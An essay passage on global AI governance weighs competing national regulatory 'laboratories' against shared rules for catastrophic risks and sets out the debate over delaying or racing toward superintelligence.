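*AI's greatest risk* (Inquirer, 2025), by a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that a unified framework is "neither achievable nor necessary". In the essay's view, each power defines the danger in a way that suits it. Americans talk about existential risk from frontier models, which makes Silicon Valley indispensable to any solution. Europeans talk about ethics and trust, where they have regulatory experience, and China talks about a global public good, which challenges Western control. The essay proposes that different systems of rules compete as "governance laboratories", so that countries can see which work best.

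Letting countries set different rules is a good way to learn about harms that people can survive. If Europe's rules on biased hiring software work better than America's, Americans can copy them. This approach is unfair when one country's failure could kill people everywhere, because people elsewhere would bear the result without having chosen the rules. There might also be no survivors to learn from the failure.

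A defender of the essay could reply that a single worldwide rule is also an experiment, and that without other rules to compare it with, it would be hard to tell when it was failing. A mistake in a universal safety test would affect every laboratory at once, like a design fault shared by identical reactor pumps. That is a strong reason to have several sets of tests, but a weaker reason to let a developer choose the regime with the loosest limit, since a country could require its companies to pass other countries' tests as well as its own. The essay calls international cooperation "indispensable", so its author may accept some common minimum for the worst dangers.

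### No added limits

Opponents of further limits argue that delay would bring medical advances too late for some people whom superintelligence might have saved. They also argue that a country that slows down alone could lose its lead to a less careful one. Bessent, for example, blames Chinese models for cyberattacks and says the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted by AP, compares the pursuit of superintelligence to Russian roulette. On this view, being first does not protect developers if the danger comes from their own system. People who delay can also choose to go faster later, but nobody would be left to correct a mistake that caused extinction.

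Defenders of speed deny that waiting is the safe choice, because deaths during a delay are irreversible too. Whether a delay is worth those deaths depends on how much it would reduce the risk, as in Nick Bostrom's model, so a person who thinks the danger is close to zero will see no reason to wait. Trump and Hubinger could place the same value on the lives lost to delay and still want opposite policies, because Trump dismisses the danger and Hubinger puts it above 10%.
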